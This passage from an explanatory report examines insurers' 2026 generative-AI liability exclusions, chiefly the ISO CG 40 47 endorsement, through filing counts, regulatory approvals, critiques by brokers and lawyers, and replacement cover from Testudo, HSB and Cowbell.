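Darryl Smith is a partner at Clyde & Co, a law firm that acts mainly for insurers. He calls the ISO forms an important step in helping insurers define, price and manage AI risks. In Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, he says the market is moving toward "more explicit risk allocation". That is fair, but under these forms the insurer allocates the risk to the policyholder.

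Not everyone who wants clear wording wants exclusions. In *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, an April 2026 article by Lerner for Business Insurance, Shawn Ram of the cyber insurer Coalition also warns about silent AI. Coalition responded by adding cover for AI-related security events to its cyber policy. Kara Higginbotham of Zurich North America told Lerner that in most cases insurers don't need to amend their policies to address AI, though some have issued endorsements to make their intent clearer. Higginbotham runs professional liability and cyber insurance, not general liability, but the remark still counts against the view that insurers had no choice but to add exclusions.

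### Marsh's case against exclusions

Marsh has made the fullest argument against generative AI exclusions. In its undated article, Marsh doesn't mention the ISO forms and says insurers should think hard before introducing such exclusions, so it probably wrote the article before the forms appeared. Marsh has an interest in the question because it has to find cover for clients when their insurers exclude something.

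Marsh argues that generative AI mostly amplifies risks that insurers already know. People worried about data privacy, harmful online content, copyright infringement and software errors long before ChatGPT. Marsh asks whether an injury stops being a bodily injury because generative AI was involved. It says insurers should not remove a policy's core coverage whenever AI is part of the cause, and should instead price the extra risk within existing types of insurance where they can.

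The word "amplifies" is the weak point in this argument. The newsletter writer insuranceintel argues that general liability insurance works because losses don't all happen at once, whereas one change to a widely used AI model could affect thousands of policyholders at the same time. If an update made a popular drafting tool undersize bolts, an insurer could face claims for a hundred collapsed canopies in the same year. Each would be a familiar kind of accident, but together the claims would resemble losses from a hurricane. Marsh concedes that limited data on losses makes some of these risks hard to price.

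Marsh also points out that older exclusions still apply when AI is involved. Besides professional services, general liability policies often exclude claims over the disclosure of personal data, and many liability policies exclude violations of privacy laws. The ISO forms therefore take away less coverage in those areas than critics imply. None of these exclusions would normally apply if a chatbot told a shopper to mix two dangerous cleaning products and the shopper was hurt, so CG 40 47 makes the biggest difference for ordinary physical injuries.

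In October 2026, Marsh chief executive John Doyle told investors that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Nick Studer, who runs the Marsh Risk business, said that where AI is a development of an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" that lead to a loss. He also described a second group of risks that expose gaps in existing insurance, and wasn't certain that any risk is unique to AI. Both were discussing broad AI exclusions, and neither named the ISO forms.

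Studer's argument still fits CG 40 47 fairly well. To decide whether the exclusion applies to the canopy, the contractor and the insurer would have to establish which parts of the drawing the software produced, what the engineer changed, and whether the bolts would have held if the crew had tightened them properly. They might need to hire experts before anyone compensated the shopper. "Impossible" is too strong, because courts already separate the causes of accidents when policies exclude cars or pollution. But a business may not know which of its software contains a generative model, whereas it usually knows whether a car was involved in an accident.

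Doyle also mentioned "very limited claim activity to date". Insurers therefore have little evidence that they need the exclusions, but they also have few claims on which to base a price for policies without them.

### Who speaks for policyholders?

Groups that represent insurance buyers have said little about the ISO forms. RIMS, the association of corporate risk managers, published *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026), but Kyle Jeziorski works for the insurance broker Founder Shield, and the article is not a RIMS position. Jeziorski says that new "industry-standard" exclusions bar cover for injuries traced to a generative AI recommendation or an automated processing system. The part about generative AI sounds like CG 40 47, but ISO's wording doesn't mention automated processing. Jeziorski advises risk managers to check their renewals for terms such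 as "algorithmic processes" and "generative models". A manager who searched for those exact phrases would miss the ISO forms, which use "generative artificial intelligence".

*Policyholders Should Negotiate To Limit AI Exclusions At Renewal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law article that the consumer group United Policyholders reprinted, mentions the ISO forms only in passing. It describes a pattern from earlier risks such as Covid-19 and cryptocurrency, in which insurers begin with exclusions that are too broad and narrow them over time. If AI follows the same pattern, businesses that renew in the first few years will get the broadest exclusions.

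The reprinted article also advises companies to keep an inventory of where they use AI so that they can answer insurers' questions accurately. If an application was wrong, the insurer may try to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it from the start. Jeff Kulikowski of the insurer Westfield Specialty told Lerner that underwriters used to ask whether and how a company used AI, and now ask which models it uses, how it chose them and how it checks their results.

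### Can a business buy the cover back?

Some policies replace the coverage that CG 40 47 removes, but they don't suit every business. The exclusion would be more of a nuisance than a danger to a business that could replace that coverage cheaply.

Testudo had launched its generative AI policy by February 2026, when Ross (2026) interviewed its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, for S&P Global. Lewin-Smith said Testudo could quote a price within an hour, based on factors such as who supplies the AI model and how the customer uses it. Before the launch, Independent Agent reported that the policy would cover bodily injury, property damage, defamation, intellectual property claims, leaked data and clients' financial losses. Testudo wanted to insure companies that use a vendor's AI, such as a retailer with a customer service chatbot. It planned to decline companies that sell generative AI as a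 service or customize a model to build their own product.

The Testudo policy is also claims-made, which suits contractors poorly. If the canopy falls six years after the job, the contractor will be covered only if it has kept renewing its AI policy throughout.

HSB, a specialty insurer owned by Munich Re, offers something closer to a direct replacement. On March 18, 2026, it announced AI liability cover for small and medium-sized companies, and its product page cites the ISO exclusions as a reason to buy it. The cover applies to the same types of injury listed in CG 40 47. It pays for defense, settlements and judgments when a business's use of AI leads to claims of bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury, according to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*.

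A shop can't buy AI liability cover directly from HSB. Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses* explains that partner insurers add the cover to their own business policies once regulators approve it, so whether a shop can get it depends on its state and its insurer. An insurer could attach the CG 40 47 exclusion and then sell the shop HSB's cover for an extra premium, and the shop would be paying more for roughly what it had before.

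Independent Agent also says that Armilla, which sells through Lloyd's as Testudo does, offers generative AI cover, but doesn't describe the terms. However, Ropes & Gray says that insurers at Lloyd's often decline risks from large language models as too unpredictable to price. HSB's Timothy Zeilman says in Insurance Business' *AI liability emerges as “the new cyber” for SMEs* that insurers don't yet know how often AI losses will happen. HSB sells the cover anyway, so uncertainty alone doesn't make the risk uninsurable.

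Trades Coverage found that no admitted standalone product replaces the cover contractors lose. HSB's cover is consistent with that finding because it is added to another policy. Testudo's policy probably is too, because Lloyd's insurers mostly sell in the US as non-admitted insurers, whose policyholders usually can't turn to a state guaranty fund if the insurer fails. A contractor may still find one of these products useful, so the finding does not mean that no cover is available.

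Insurers have introduced more AI cover since the Trades Coverage review ended in July. In September, Beazley added endorsements for AI system shutdowns and regulatory penalties (Recamara, 2026, *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*). CFC put its AI cover in an intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Neither insurer's cover would help the injured shopper.

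In November, the cyber insurer Cowbell introduced a standalone AI liability policy for small and medium-sized American businesses. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) links the policy to the spread of the ISO exclusions. It is for businesses that deploy AI agents to act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). A contractor whose engineer only used an AI drafting tool would need to check whether the policy applies and whether it covers bodily injury and property damage.

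The market is growing, but a small contractor still has to know that it needs a policy and find the right one. Erin Kenneally thinks insurers are still excluding AI faster than they are covering it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She was speaking about AI exclusions in general, and her company, DLTASKOP, aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk.

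### Two meanings of "clarify"

People who say that the ISO forms "clarify" coverage may mean that the forms make it easier to predict what an insurer will pay. They may also mean that the forms only spell out what the policy already meant, so the policyholder loses nothing. But an exclusion can make payment easier to predict and still take away coverage, as a clear exclusion for all fires would.

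The second meaning is hard to defend for the canopy. Unless the professional services exclusion or something similar already ruled out cover for the claim, the contractor was covered before CG 40 47 and may not be afterward.

The forms make it easier to predict the outcome of some claims, such as one over a defamatory advertisement that a chatbot wrote. With the endorsement, the contractor and the insurer in the canopy case no longer have to argue about what the policy's silence on AI meant, but they can still argue about whether the software or the crew brought the canopy down.

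An insurer could clarify coverage without reducing it by adding a sentence to its CGL policy confirming that the use of generative AI does not, by itself, change what the policy covers. The policy's exclusions would still apply, and the insurer could charge for any extra risk.

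## How many insurers have adopted the exclusions?

Dozens of insurers have filed with state regulators to exclude generative AI, but nobody seems to have published a count of the policies that contain an ISO exclusion. Most figures in the press are counts of these filings. A filing shows that an insurer is preparing to use an AI exclusion, but the insurer can still sell a contractor a policy without one.

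### From a form to a customer's policy

The exclusions change a customer's cover only when the insurer attaches the endorsement to the policy, usually at renewal, but reports often use "adopted" to describe one of several earlier steps. An insurer first needs authority to use the wording in a state. Many insurers let Verisk file ISO forms on their behalf, so they can use the new forms without submitting anything once ISO's filing takes effect in that state. Others file the ISO wording themselves or their own version. The regulator may then approve the filing, reject it or leave it undecided, and in some states the insurer can go ahead if the regulator doesn't object within a set period.

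Filing figures can overstate use because insurers often file forms to keep in reserve. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls such a form a "back-pocket tool". The insurer may save it for customers it considers risky, or file it long before it is ready to use the wording so that the state's approval process can begin. AIG, for example, filed a generative AI exclusion and told regulators it had no plans to implement it, according to press reports that MoneyGeek cites.

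The same figures can also understate use, because an insurer that relies on Verisk's filing may never appear in them. Most surplus lines insurers won't appear either, because they sell outside the state-licensed market and generally don't have to file their forms. Independent Agent reported that some of them were using AI exclusions before ISO's became available. Fenwick says that at 2026 renewals an insurer may narrow AI cover through a revised base form or a changed definition, which a search for AI exclusions could miss.

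### Who has filed?

Insuraviews, a company that sells data on insurers' filings, looked at more than 40,000 forms of all kinds filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026. About 38% were exclusions, twice as many as the forms that extended coverage. Its presenters said seven insurers had made over 60% of the generative AI filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone had made almost 28%. They called this "a coordinated market adjustment". But filings that use the same ISO wording will look coordinated even if each insurer decided independently.

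According to the Big "I" account of the presentation, insurers filed about 40% of the generative AI exclusions for umbrella and excess policies, which sit above the CGL policy. The presenters concluded that insurers were protecting these upper layers first and that primary insurers would follow. The article's table seems to support them, listing 5,498 exclusions for umbrella and excess policies and 2,389 for CGL.

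However, the table appears to count exclusions of every kind. Its rows add up to 13,858, close to the roughly 15,000 exclusions Insuraviews found in total, including those for war, cyber incidents and PFAS chemicals. Umbrella and excess policies also make up about 40% of the table, so either AI exclusions are no more concentrated in those policies than other exclusions are, or someone mistakenly applied the overall percentage to AI.

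An AI exclusion in the upper layer can still hurt a business whose CGL policy has none. Suppose the contractor whose canopy fell has a $1 million CGL limit and a $5 million umbrella policy with an AI exclusion. If a court awards the injured shopper $3 million, the CGL insurer pays the first $1 million and the contractor may owe the remaining $2 million.

The largest count of AI exclusions comes from Trades Coverage, the insurance marketplace that reviewed state filings through July 31, 2026. Rosanes reports that it found 4,078 "state-level records" in 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from zero in mid-2025, and that 2,369 were in force. Monthly "supporting filings" peaked at 413 in February.

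Rosanes doesn't define a record. Because the article counts supporting filings separately, one filing can probably produce several records, and "state-level" suggests that the same form counts again in each state. If each subsidiary's use of each form also counts separately, a group with four subsidiaries that files two forms in all 50 jurisdictions would create 400 records, and ten such groups would account for nearly the whole total.

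The 4,078 records also can't all be ISO forms for CGL policies, because Trades Coverage included umbrella, businessowners and E&O policies. Verisk was still planning its businessowners exclusions for the second half of 2026, so the businessowners records are probably mostly insurers' own wording.

The closest thing to a count of insurers comes from *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It says more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. That is a small share of American insurers by number, but the filers CSIS names include some of the largest: Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax.

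These insurers did not all file the same exclusion. Rosanes says five of them had filed by April to use "the ISO forms or proprietary equivalents", but doesn't say which insurer chose which. Berkley's best-known exclusion is the absolute one for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. The evidence about general liability coverage is clearer for Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, which asked to exclude AI-related damages from that coverage, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

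### Is the exclusion on "thousands of CGL policies"?

In September 2026, Rosanes published an article headlined "ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies". The headline seems to be based on the 2,369 records in force.

A record in force presumably means that an insurer may use the wording in that state, but it doesn't mean that the insurer has sold any policies containing it. The headline also describes all the exclusions as ISO wording on CGL policies, although the count includes insurers' own wording and several other types of policy.

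The headline could still be true, but the number of records is not enough to confirm it. One large insurer that added CG 40 47 to every small-business renewal could put it on thousands of policies within weeks while accounting for only a handful of records. But most of the insurers behind the 2,369 records may be holding the forms in reserve.

Two days later, the same author published *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026), which has nearly the opposite emphasis and describes a market "split on coverage with no clear standard yet". Both headlines could be accurate if a few big insurers use the exclusions heavily and most others haven't changed their policies.

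### Have regulators held the forms back?

In April, the technology news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. PYMNTS adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests and that the exclusions began taking effect as early as January.

Insuraviews reported a much lower approval rate for roughly the same months, just over 41%, but found that regulators had rejected fewer than 1% of the filings. More than half were neither approved nor rejected, and many were probably still waiting for a decision. Counting only decided filings would raise Insuraviews' approval rate to about 98%, well above The Information's figure, so the two must also have counted different sets of filings. CSIS says The Information looked at requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, which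 could explain part of the difference.

The Insuraviews presenters said that when regulators did reject an AI exclusion, the reasons included overly broad wording, missing or inadequate definitions of generative AI, and conflicts with new state AI laws. Regulators also objected to wording on the duty to defend, apparently because it removed that duty. The ISO forms define generative AI and don't mention the duty to defend, so those two objections probably concerned insurers' own drafts. The objection to broad wording could more easily apply to the ISO forms, which don't specify whose use of AI counts. The presenters thought regulators might later ask for more specific language.

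One presenter also said that regulators see the exclusions as "a standard risk management tool rather than a restriction of coverage". Regulators may well see them that way, but a policyholder whose claim is denied under one has still lost cover.

An insurer that has won approval for an AI exclusion still has to decide whether to use it, but some commentary treats approval as if the cover had already gone. LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, opens by saying that carriers in all 50 states have won approval to exclude AI from standard liability policies. Trades Coverage's count, which ran to the end of July, a month after that article, had no record from Minnesota. CSIS more accurately says that insurers are "securing the option" to remove AI cover.

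### Forecasts and first reports

Before the forms became available, George Lewin-Smith of Testudo told Independent Agent that 95% of carriers "will immediately employ these exclusions". Verisk staff also predicted rapid adoption. Both companies stood to gain from it, since Testudo sells replacement cover and Verisk supplies the forms.

Brokers reported much slower adoption. In April 2026, John Farley of Gallagher told Lerner that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt the ISO exclusions and that "we're just at the very beginning". Greg Eskins of Marsh said the market had been restrained about making drastic changes, whether to exclude AI or expressly cover it. Both specialize in cyber insurance, so they may see fewer general liability policies than some of their colleagues. Also, if renewals were spread evenly over the year, only about a quarter of annual policies would have come up for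 renewal between January 1 and then.

Even so, Lewin-Smith was wrong about "immediately". If nearly every insurer had started using the forms in January, brokers at two of the world's largest firms would have noticed by April. The 95% figure could still prove right over a longer period.

By July, Joe Lam of Verisk reported more conversations with insurers about the exclusions but told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many were adopting them. He added that any new endorsement attracts a lot of interest, so interest isn't good evidence of use. Alana McMullin of Lathrop GPM, who was seeing more filings, expected "rapid adoption of some version of an AI exclusion" in most types of insurance. Her prediction is broader than Testudo's because it also covers insurers' own exclusions and exclusions on D&O policies.

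A CSIS paper warns that AI exclusions could become normal for the first time in the next round of renewals. Yet it also says that commercial general liability (CGL) and product liability insurance still cover claims for bodily injury and property damage from AI defects "(at least for now)". The coverage claim is weak evidence about the ISO forms, because it comes from a chart that the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, published in October 2025, before the forms took effect.

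The Insuraviews presenters expect AI exclusions to split into two kinds. Some insurers would exclude AI completely, and others would restore cover for AI that the customer has disclosed and an insurer can audit. Counting exclusions would then become less useful, because two policies could each contain one and still treat the same accident differently.

### Why an insurer might wait

An insurer that adds CG 40 47 may lose customers to one that doesn't. If two insurers offer a restaurant the same limits at the same price, a broker who reads both quotes will recommend the one without the exclusion. McMullin cites this kind of market pressure as a reason for insurers to hesitate, and expects some to cover AI for an extra premium instead.

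The pressure is stronger when insurers are short of business. The Big "I" describes a "softening market", in which insurers compete harder for customers, and lists several kinds of cover insurers were expanding in early 2026. An insurer that is adding benefits to attract businesses has less reason to attach an exclusion that competitors could use to sell against it.

Brokers can also object directly. Marsh's chief executive criticized broad AI exclusions in October, Saini reported, and Marsh places enough business that an insurer has to take its complaints seriously. Haynes Boone, a law firm that represents policyholders, reminds buyers that the AI exclusion an underwriter proposes may be negotiable. An insurer can therefore have an exclusion filed and approved and still drop it from a policy in the last week before renewal.

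Small firms have less of this bargaining power. A two-person plumbing firm that renews automatically may not notice the endorsement, so its insurer risks little by adding it. Competition also discourages insurers from adding the exclusion only while some of them leave it out. If most insurers that cover plumbers started using CG 40 47, the rest could add it without losing many customers, and use of the form could rise quickly after a slow start.

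### The autumn 2026 renewals

By early December 2026, nearly every annual CGL policy had come up for renewal at least once since the forms became available. Insurers and large brokers should therefore be able to count the endorsements in their own records.

The trade press reported that the exclusions were spreading. In October, Recamara (2026), in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, pointed to the ISO forms and wrote that brokers were urging businesses to check their cover. In November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, said that AI exclusions were spreading through both CGL and E&O policies and that most clients hadn't checked theirs. If Lucas is right that most clients hadn't checked, a survey of policyholders would not give a reliable count of the insurers using the exclusions.

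"Spreading" could mean that the few carriers Farley described in April have become a few dozen, or many more. In December, Lyons still described insurers as deciding how much AI risk to keep and how much to exclude. An insurer that spent 2026 deciding may first attach the form in 2027, so a business that found no exclusion at its last renewal should check again at the next one.
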